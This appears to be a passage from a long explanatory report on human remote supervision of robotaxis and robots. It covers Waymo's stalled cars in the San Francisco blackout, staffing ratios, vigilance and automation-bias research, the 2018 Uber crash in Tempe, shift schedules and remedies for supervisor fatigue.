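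| About 5 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise far above normal and answers slow down |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out; a stalled Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:43 p.m. | A dispatcher phones Waymo about a car blocking crews at another fire, and is still on hold ten minutes later |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service and hurries to park or recall its cars |
| 6–8 p.m. | Reports to the city about driverless cars reach their peak |

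Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble at dark signals in the first few hours. The firefighters at the substation had trouble with a Waymo car during that time, but it is unclear from the city's account whether a signal was involved.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and more than 96 per cent of these ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo points out that the total includes stops caused by congestion and other drivers, so it doesn't measure the backlog. Its filing doesn't include the number of requests or how long the cars waited for answers. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but it seems to have confused stops with cars. It also counted at least 63 cars that somebody had to retrieve by hand.

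The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless vehicles that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, stalled Waymo cars blocked public transport, delaying one city transit vehicle by 41 minutes. The city thinks the true number is higher because its staff were too busy to record every incident.

A second queue formed on Waymo's phone line for emergency services. Dispatchers made 31 calls totalling two hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold. One person's call lasted 53 minutes. Waymo had an earlier warning on 8 June 2025, when five calls totalling 38 minutes brought no effective response until the mayor texted the company. A dispatcher on hold may know that an ambulance is stuck behind a particular car, which would make her call more urgent than most requests from the cars.

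*When Stopping Fails* (2026), a paper on stranded driverless vehicles, suggests that better remote assistance could reduce the need for first responders to deal with them. On 20 December, remote assistance could not keep up, so firefighters and police had to deal with the vehicles.

### Official questions after the blackout

A Waymo representative told a state commission hearing on 9 January 2026 that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The company first treated the number of stops as confidential but released it three weeks later.

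On 2 March a committee of the city's Board of Supervisors held its own hearing. Waymo apologised and agreed that the city relies too much on first responders to remove the company's cars. It declined to say how long the cars had blocked traffic, how many remote staff it has for its fleet, or when it would be able to answer faster.

The city wants the state to require emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet, and joint exercises to test them. It also wants the location and duration of each stop, which would show whether cars tend to get stuck near fire stations or on evacuation routes. That request is reasonable because only the company can currently see that pattern.

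### Ways to survive a surge

An operator can answer requests in a better order, reduce the number of requests, add supervisors or withdraw robots. The table shows the effect of each remedy in the invented example, where supervisors receive 11,300 requests an hour and can answer 8,400.

| Remedy | Effect |
|---|---|
| Answer the most dangerous requests first | The queue keeps growing, but if 5 per cent of requests are urgent, those get an answer almost at once |
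| Send one answer to many robots | If the 800 cars go back to 1.5 requests an hour, utilisation returns to 54 per cent |
| Cut needless requests | The queue stops growing if the 800 cars ask no more than about six times an hour |
| Call in reserve staff | 25 more supervisors stop the growth; 73 more also clear a backlog of 1,450 within 15 minutes |
| Withdraw robots | The queue stops growing once 290 of the 800 cars have parked |

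Handling urgent requests first takes few extra resources, but the operator has to know which ones are urgent. A car stopped at a dark signal may not detect that it is blocking a fire engine two vehicles back, so a call from a dispatcher should move that car's request to the front of the queue. Order also matters when robots block each other. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, noticed that some stalled cars blocked others, and argued that freeing them may require treating the fleet as one system. Smith, a critic of the industry's emergency planning, also warned that a poor method of sorting and assigning requests can make delays keep growing beyond what a staff shortage would cause. Waymo told the city's committee that it has since created a form of triage.

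Supervisors save the most work when one answer serves many robots. Waymo, for example, can now mark a region as having lost power, which gives every car there the context it previously had to request. This works for facts that are the same for every robot, but each car must still check its own junction for hazards such as a crossing cyclist. A mistake in a shared answer would affect the whole group, so a second person should confirm the answer, and it should expire as the lights come back on.

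Reducing the number of requests is harder to judge. Waymo says its updates will let cars cross junctions with dark traffic signals "more decisively". This is an improvement if supervisors were only confirming plans that were already correct, but if they were catching mistakes, the cars will now make those mistakes at the junction. Waymo could settle this by publishing how often a supervisor's answer at a dark signal differed from the car's own plan. An operator should make that comparison before a surge in requests, because long queues create pressure to let robots act alone when they are less certain.

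Reserve staff help only if they can start quickly. In the example, the backlog grows by about 48 requests for every minute they take to log in. They also need the right certification, and they can't all be in the same building in case it loses power. Waymo has centres in four cities and can move work between them. This protects it well against the loss of one centre, but less well against a surge that exceeds the capacity of all four.

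Withdrawing robots is the surest way to reduce supervisors' workload if it starts early. Zoox says it monitors how busy its supervisors are in real time and will reduce the number of available robotaxis, bring in more supervisors or transfer sessions to another centre. In San Francisco, the city's reports peaked after Waymo suspended its service, presumably because its cars still had to park or get home through the same dark streets. Some of Waymo's own facilities had also lost power, so it had started recalling cars at about 3 p.m. Sending every robot back to a depot may therefore add requests when supervisors are already busy. It would usually be better to park the robots nearby, out of the way.

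The signal to withdraw robots should be a sudden rise in similar requests rather than a long queue, because by the time the queue is long, the operator is already late. Waymo now has an internal alert for a sudden rise in requests about failed traffic signals. A patrol robot's operator could set a similar alert for several robots reporting locked or unlit doors within a minute, which would suggest a power cut more than a coordinated burglary.

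### What a staffing ratio leaves out

In the February 2026 figures used above, Waymo had one supervisor on duty for every 43 vehicles, but those figures are now out of date. By August the company was deploying cars in 15 US cities, up from six in February (The Star, *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches*, 2026). Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026) put September traffic in California alone at about 357,000 rides a week, compared with 400,000 nationwide in February. Nearly half the miles carry no passenger, so ride counts understate how much driving could produce a request.

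Even a current ratio of cars to supervisors would be a poor measure of workload, which also depends on how often the cars request help and how long each request takes. If each of a supervisor's 43 cars requested help once every two hours and each request took ten seconds, she would be busy for 6 per cent of her shift. If each car requested help three times an hour and each request took 30 seconds, the work would take 107 per cent of her shift.

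How many robots one supervisor can support depends on how often the robots request help. All seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey questioned refused to disclose that rate, according to his office. Publicly available figures set only a very loose upper limit on it. Waymo's cars drove more than four million miles a week in February, or about 24,000 an hour. If each request took 30 seconds, 70 supervisors working without a pause could answer one for every 2.8 miles driven. The true rate is probably far lower, but nobody outside the company can show that.

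In its letter to Senator Markey, Waymo says that requests for help per mile have fallen materially, and that the raw number of requests doesn't matter for understanding how well its system drives, mainly because the cars resolve the vast majority of them before a supervisor answers. This is a fair objection to treating each request as a failure of the car. But a supervisor may already have started studying the scene when the car withdraws its request, so it can still take up her time. Waymo's claim also describes ordinary conditions, whereas at the dark traffic signals in San Francisco, cars that had requested confirmation waited for it.

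Companies could more usefully report the number of requests that reach a person, the handling time, and the longest waits in the busiest hour of each month. Sharing these figures with regulators in confidence would address most of the companies' concern about competitors, but cities would still have to plan without them. On 31 March 2026, Markey (2026) asked NHTSA to investigate the companies' remote assistance.

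### Experiments with one person and several vehicles

Published estimates of how many vehicles or robots one person can supervise range from 2 to 12. In *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*, Bogg and Birrell (2025) attribute much of this spread to studies that combined monitoring with intervening. They tested only monitoring, by having each of 24 people watch simulated cars around Coventry, England, and hand any car that needed help to an imaginary colleague.

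In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026), each participant did four 15-minute trials, with three, five, seven and nine cars on one large screen. The cars often stopped for about 20 seconds for ordinary reasons, such as a red light. About once every ten minutes, each car also stopped for longer in a way meant to tempt the participant to intervene.

People understood the situation best with five cars and monitored best with five to seven. The paper's abstract says people could manage short surges to nine cars without significant loss, but Coventry University's *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025) says performance "dropped considerably" at nine. An operator should plan for a considerable drop until somebody tests longer surges, especially as 15-minute trials cannot show the effects of a full shift.

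Watching the cars, rather than responding to them, limited how many one person could supervise. People took an average of 13 seconds to respond, and nine cars produced about 54 of the longer stops an hour, so responding to all of them would take only a fifth of the hour. This helps explain how Waymo could have 43 cars per supervisor when the Coventry team recommends about five, because Waymo's supervisors don't watch the cars between requests. In a later review, *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?*, Bogg, Birrell and colleagues (2026) note that some companies propose more than 30 vehicles per person, and see a widening gap between what is commercially desirable and what may be appropriate.

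*Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025) tested how 23 people handled several requests at once. One to four simulated cars reached roadworks at the same time, and each person had two minutes to guide them all through. The three ways to guide a car were drawing a path with the mouse, placing points for the car to connect, and choosing one of the paths the car suggested.

When participants received more requests, they missed more of them and left cars unattended for longer. Their average workload rating, on a 20-point scale, rose from 5.5 with one request to 9.5 with four. The rating varied by a similar amount with the method of answering, from 6.1 for choosing a suggested path to 8.0 for placing points and 9.7 for drawing. The number of missed requests also rose fastest with drawing. One supervisor can therefore support more robots if the robots propose plans, provided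 she still checks each plan before approving it. The participants were 28 or younger and had no experience of the work, and the simulation had no transmission delay, so the ranking of the three methods should apply to real supervisors better than the exact scores do.

One person can supervise far more robots in other settings. Mobility Engineering's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) reports that one person supervised more than 100 ground and aerial robots without an undue workload. Robots in a swarm can share a task, so one order may direct many of them. But guide robots taking 100 travellers to different gates would raise 100 separate questions, so the swarm result is probably of very little use to their operator.

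Supervising too few vehicles also caused problems. In the Coventry experiment, people watching only three cars tended to micromanage and called for help that the cars didn't need. Across all the trials, the longer a car stood still, the more likely people were to intervene, whether or not it had a problem. More than half of the needless interventions happened while passengers were getting in or out. People who expected a visual alert when a car had been stationary for ten seconds intervened more often when the alert didn't appear, perhaps because it had reassured them that the car had detected the stop. Supervisors who watch their robots could therefore add to a surge in their own workload during a traffic jam by stepping in to help cars that are only waiting their turn.

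## Why supervisors miss things, and what keeps them alert

Participants in the Coventry experiment had to watch their cars and judge for themselves when one was in trouble, whereas a Waymo supervisor waits for a car to send a request. People fail at these two jobs in different ways.

Supervisors who watch for trouble typically fail by missing it. A guard with six patrol robots on his screens may see empty corridors for three hours, then overlook a propped-open fire door. Supervisors who answer requests get an alert when a decision is needed, so they typically fail by answering too hastily or with too little information. The supervisor who gave the wrong "No" about the school bus in Austin was answering a request. According to Waymo's letter to Senator Markey, a supervisor returns to a general pool after each answer, and her next request comes from another car. She therefore has to understand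 every scene from scratch.

Some jobs combine answering requests with watching for rare events. A specialist who checks a patrol robot's alerts does both if only one alert in several hundred is real.

### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay missed more German submarines as each patrol went on. They were well trained and had good reason to try hard, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter on monitoring by tank crews and similar teams. In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to study why they missed them.

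Mackworth built a test that resembled a radar screen. A pointer like a clock hand moved in regular steps against a plain white background, and participants had to report its occasional double jumps. Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat the Mackworth Clock* gives the rate as about 12 double jumps per half-hour, in sessions that usually lasted two hours. At one step a second, that is about one double jump every 150 steps.

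Accuracy fell by about 10 per cent in the first half-hour and more slowly after that. Many later experiments found the same decline, known as the vigilance decrement. At least half of the loss usually comes within 15 minutes, and the decline is complete after 20 to 35 minutes. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reproduces results from three laboratories that each used about 30 signals an hour. Even fresh observers detected only about 85 per cent of the signals in one laboratory and around 70 per cent in the other two, and these rates later fell to about 75 per cent and just over 50 per cent.

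The number of screens has a less predictable effect. When one researcher gave people three displays to monitor, their performance declined from the first signal. Other teams used between 6 and 36 sources and found little or no decline over several hours, although people missed signals throughout. A steady hit rate over a shift therefore doesn't prove that a supervisor is catching enough signals.

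Researchers still disagree about why people miss more signals the longer they keep watch. People may become worse at telling a signal from the background, more reluctant to report a doubtful one, or inattentive for short periods. Two studies published in 1963 reached opposite conclusions, one attributing the misses to reluctance and the other to a reduced ability to tell signals from the background. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes a recent study that found all three causes, but later studies with the same method confirmed only reluctance and lapses of attention.

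What an employer should do depends on why a guard failed to report a problem. Sharper video won't help a guard who saw an open door but decided it wasn't worth reporting. He needs to know that his manager welcomes reports he's unsure about. A guard whose mind has wandered needs a break.

### Rare targets and rusty skills

People also miss things that rarely appear, even when they haven't been watching for long. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search for tools in pictures that resembled X-rayed baggage. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the bags contained one, and 30 per cent when only one bag in 100 did. This low-prevalence effect occurs because people learn that "nothing there" is nearly always correct and become quicker to say it.

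An older experiment in *The vigilance decrement* supports the same conclusion. Participants saw a row of six discs every two seconds, and one disc was slightly larger on between 2 and 36 per cent of trials. When larger discs were more common, people found more of them but also gave more false alarms, which suggests that they had become more willing to say yes.

In 2007 Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff challenged the baggage result. They argued that many misses were slips of the hand by people who had got used to pressing "no", and the effect largely disappeared when participants could correct their last answer. Wolfe's group later found that people still missed rare targets in harder searches, and that newly trained airport screeners did so too. For a security company, an "undo" button that works for a few seconds after a specialist dismisses an alert is easy to add and can help her correct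 a slip, but it won't help if she never properly examined the intruder alert.

Supervisors also lose skill at tasks they rarely perform. In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate the tasks they understand and leave people the ones they cannot automate, which tend to be the hardest. Supervisors get less practice because the machine does the routine work, and they have to take over when something is already wrong, without having followed the events that led up to it. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training people.

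Her argument was based on industrial plants, where operators had once run the process by hand. Most robotaxi supervisors never take the controls, so they have no driving skill to lose on the job. They may judge blocked lanes every day but handle a case with an injured pedestrian only once in their careers. As the robots improve, requests about blocked lanes will also become less common, and supervisors will get less practice at reading street scenes.

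### Trusting the robot too much, or its alarms too little

Automation bias can make a person with a good computer aid perform worse than a person with none. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka and colleagues asked students to monitor instruments in a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. These students missed events that the aid failed to point out, and they followed its wrong advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it. Students without the aid monitored the instruments better.

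A company may struggle to detect when supervisors approve a robot's plans without checking them. Suppose that 99 per cent of the plans are sound. A supervisor who approves everything without looking will work fast and be right 99 per cent of the time. If a manager audits 50 of her approvals at random, there is a 61 per cent chance that all 50 plans were sound and she gets a perfect score.

Repeated false alarms have the opposite effect. In experiments by James Bliss and colleagues in the 1990s, most people responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. A specialist who did the same with a patrol robot whose alerts are correct only 4.5 per cent of the time, as in the earlier example, would ignore more than nine real threats in ten. Analysts who defend computer networks already work under similar conditions. They have to investigate each alert individually although most are false,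 according to *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance*.

Such alarm fatigue is not inevitable. In 2009, Christopher Wickens and colleagues studied real collision alerts in American air traffic control. Nearly half were false, but the researchers found no evidence that controllers were ignoring the true ones. Controllers had often acted before the alert sounded, because they were following the aircraft themselves. A remote security specialist usually can't see the situation for herself until she opens the alert, so she is probably more like the laboratory participants.

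### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds:

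| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The safety driver looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The software detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle |
| 1.2 | The software determines that a collision is imminent and suppresses braking for one second |
| About 1 | The safety driver looks up |
| 0.02 | She begins to steer; the car hits the pedestrian at 39 mph |

The safety driver had been streaming a television show. She spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, including 26.5 seconds straight on an earlier pass along the same stretch of road. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Investigators ruled out driver fatigue, drug use and inexperience, so a policy aimed only at fatigue would not have saved the pedestrian.

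The software kept changing its classification of the pedestrian between vehicle, bicycle and other. With each change it treated her as a new object and ignored her earlier positions, so it never predicted her path. It also could not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its safety drivers for that. Uber intended the one-second suppression to prevent needless hard braking and give the safety driver time to act. After that second, the software still would not brake hard, because it was too late to avoid the crash and Uber had not designed the software to brake hard only to reduce the impact. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference.

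The company had made the safety driver's job harder. About five months before the crash, it cut the staff in each test car from two people to one. Cameras recorded the safety drivers, but managers rarely reviewed the video. The company had no safety division or dedicated safety manager.

The NTSB named the safety driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and failure to address complacency, the pedestrian's crossing, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. In *Death By Uber 4*, Green finds this ranking inexplicable. He argues that 72 routine laps of the test route made a loss of vigilance inevitable, and that the term "complacency" attributes the fault to the driver's state of mind.

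"Inevitable" is too strong a word for the behavior of someone who chose to watch a show. The laboratory decline in detection is perhaps 10 or 20 percentage points, and those participants were at least looking at the clock. But the official report supports much of Green's case. It says people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures and detect fewer failures when failures are rare. A company that leaves people alone with a car that almost never fails should expect some of them to use their phones.

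When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again. A new camera system alerted the safety driver and a manager if the driver looked away from the road for several seconds. The company also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift.

### What recent experiments tested

Researchers have recently tested supervisors' screens and controls more thoroughly than supervisors' endurance. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, had 18 people monitor a simulated car or drone. After about ten seconds, up to three other vehicles converged on it at 15 metres a second. Participants followed the scene on three large monitors, through a vest that vibrated to show where each hazard was, or both.

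Participants rated their awareness higher with the vest than with the screens alone, even when the screens were off, and reported no increase in workload. They reported lower awareness and a higher workload when monitoring the drone than when monitoring the car. However, in an earlier comparison, the questionnaire used for these ratings reflected confidence more than accurate knowledge. The test also favored the vest because the simulator had the location of every hazard. A real guide robot can make a vest vibrate only for hazards it has detected.

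Two other recent studies concern how supervisors control a vehicle. In *Revisiting Direct Control* (2026), 18 people drove a full-size vehicle remotely around an obstacle course, once with each of three displays. *Guiding, not Driving* (2025) tested an interface for sending commands to a vehicle that drives itself.

| Experiment | Participants | Vehicles at once | Response times, errors and workload |
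|---|---|---|---|
| Coventry monitoring trials | 24 people | 3 to 9, simulated | 13 seconds to respond on average; many needless interventions |
| Colley and colleagues | 23 mostly young people with no experience of the work | 1 to 4, simulated | More missed requests and higher workload as requests increased |
| Wang and colleagues | 18 postgraduates and research staff | 1, simulated | Self-rated workload, higher for the drone; no response times |
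| *Revisiting Direct Control* | 18 people, 13 with little or no experience | 1, real | Recorded lap times, collisions and workload |
| *Guiding, not Driving* | 12 experienced remote operators and 2 developers of such systems | Not a test of numbers | Usability study |

Only *Guiding, not Driving* relied on professionals, and it studied an interface's usability, not how often they missed things. Colley and colleagues describe their results as a best case and call for tests of prolonged exposure.

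The tests were also short. The vigilance decrement takes 20 to 35 minutes to develop fully, so even the 15-minute Coventry trials ended too early to show its full effect. A more useful study would follow working supervisors through whole shifts and compare their answers in the first and last hours.

### Shifts and breaks in 2026

Companies are already running long shifts without published evidence of this kind. Interiano describes 12-hour shifts at Aurora, and the other companies' letters give these arrangements:

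| Company | Working time | Breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 12-hour day or night shifts, alternating three and four days a week | Lunch and other breaks of unstated length, away from the workstation |
| May Mobility | 6 hours 55 minutes of active work | 10 minutes for every 75 worked, plus a 30-minute lunch |
| Tesla | Typically 7.5 hours of active work, at most five days in a row | Two of 15 minutes, plus a 30-minute lunch |
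| Waymo | Typically nine-hour shifts, such as 9 p.m. to 6 a.m. | Supervisors can log out when they need to; no fixed breaks stated |

If their breaks are evenly spaced, May Mobility supervisors work for about an hour at a time and Tesla supervisors for nearly two. Aurora's schedule averages 42 hours a week, including breaks.

All of these stretches would be too long for continuous watching, because a watcher's performance usually reaches its lowest level before even May Mobility's first break. They may be reasonable for answering requests, since each request brings a new scene and an alert, unlike another step of Mackworth's clock. Whether they are depends largely on how often requests come. A supervisor with steady requests might tire from the work itself, while one on a quiet night shift could wait for hours and then have to judge a difficult scene in seconds. The companies keep request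 rates confidential, so outsiders can't tell which problem their supervisors have.

Aurora's night shifts deserve the closest look, because people monitor less well after sleeping badly. Aurora's fatigue programme includes special time off and protects staff who report being tired. Waymo encourages tired supervisors to log out, but this relies on them noticing their own fatigue and feeling free to stop. May Mobility also has managers assess each supervisor before every shift and watch for fatigue during the day.

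The companies could settle much of this with their own logs. They could plot wrong answers against hours since the start of the shift, and again against minutes since the last break, which would show whether a 12-hour shift is too long.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Breaks are the best-supported way to keep supervisors alert. Mackworth found that a half-hour rest or a telephone call during the watch reduced or removed the decline in performance. In a 1958 experiment, 30-second pauses every five minutes markedly reduced both missed signals and slow responses, and took up only about a tenth of the time. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, so control-room posters that do the same probably won't help.

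The same results suggest rotating guards between duties. Two guards could swap every half-hour, one watching the screens while the other walks the building, so that each gets a long rest from watching without the site paying for idle time. The evidence is indirect because the experiments tested rest, not a change of duties. A swap also loses information unless the guard leaving the screens tells the other what he has been following.

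Devices that check whether someone is awake are much less convincing. Railways have long used pedals and buttons that a driver must press regularly. *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (2026) cites studies in which drivers learned to respond so automatically that they kept passing the check even when their vigilance was low. An eye-tracking camera's check is harder to pass out of habit, and it would have caught the supervisor in Tempe looking at a phone. But it can't detect when a supervisor is looking at the screen and thinking about something else. Tesla says its software detects inattentive supervisors but doesn't explain how.

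Planted test cases make the events a supervisor watches for less rare. Airport X-ray machines can insert a picture of a weapon into the image of a real bag and notify the screener afterwards that it was a test. In vigilance experiments, people who trained with frequent signals did better later, even when signals had become rare. Mackworth found that feedback on performance could prevent vigilance from declining. In a 2007 baggage study by Wolfe and colleagues, short bursts of frequent targets with full feedback helped people keep finding rare ones afterwards. Nobody seems to have published such a test with robot supervisors, but a specialist who checks images from a patrol robot does a task very similar to baggage screening.

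Suppose a supervisor checks 285 alerts in a shift and hardly ever sees a real intruder. If her employer adds 15 recordings of staged break-ins, one alert in 20 shows a threat. The employer also learns how many threats she misses, which it can rarely learn from ordinary alerts. Supervisors who approve plans can be tested with recorded scenes that include a bad plan, and anyone who approves everything will fail the first test.

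The software must keep planted cases away from real robots, guards and police. If a report of a planted intruder reached guards or police, armed officers could respond, as they did to the cancelled alert at Kenwood High School. The software should tell the specialist that the case was a test as soon as they answer, and withdraw it immediately if a real request arrives.

Practice is the natural remedy for the problem Bainbridge described, and companies already offer some. Waymo retrains its supervisors every six months, and May Mobility turns poorly handled sessions into simulations. In one experiment, people did several hundred practice trials, until they could spot the target almost automatically, and their performance then stayed steady throughout the watch. This kind of practice should work for a cue that always looks much the same, such as a flashing stop arm. It is less likely to help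 with a judgment that depends on context, such as whether an injured person is under the car. For those judgments, supervisors need to practice on varied and difficult scenes more often than twice a year.

People generally monitor sounds more reliably than screens, and they do better still when they can both see and hear the same signal. A robot's request should therefore make a sound as well as appear on the display, as long as false alerts don't frequently make the same sound.

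### What a request-only design gives up

The surest way to avoid the lapses that come with long monitoring is to have supervisors answer requests from the robots instead of watching them continuously. In February 2026, Waymo had 3,000 cars and about 70 people answering requests at any moment. Continuous watching, at the five cars per person that the Coventry team recommends, would have required 600 people at a time. Many of them would have seen nothing important for weeks, and people miss the most under those conditions.

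But a robot will not send a request if it doesn't detect that it is in trouble. The software in Tempe tracked the pedestrian for more than four seconds and detected the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact. If it had called a remote supervisor then, transmission both ways at Waymo's current US speeds would have left the supervisor about 0.9 seconds to understand the scene and reply. Waymo says its requests are not meant to help with collision avoidance, which its cars must handle alone.

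Human supervisors are better used to watch for slower dangers, which robots may be especially bad at recognising. Sinha and colleagues argue that nobody can list all the common-sense rules a general-purpose robot would need, and that the harm from breaking one may come much later. For example, a guide robot might set a brisk pace for a traveller with a heart condition. If it stays inside its map and hits nothing, nothing prompts it to call a supervisor, but a person who saw the traveller's face might tell it to slow down.

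Supervisors can't always check on a robot when they suspect a problem. Tesla's supervisors can connect to a car only when the company's software assigns them to it. This makes misuse harder, but it also stops them from quickly checking a car that has just given a strange answer. An operator could let supervisors open a view-only feed themselves and could log each time they do.

Operators can also schedule short watches when a robot's judgment is least proven, such as during its first week in a new terminal or just after a software update. Limiting each watch to twenty minutes would avoid much of the vigilance decrement, and a different person could take each turn. Airport gate staff and cleaners already see the guide robots all day. If each robot has a clearly marked stop button and a number to call, these workers can act on a problem the robot has missed.
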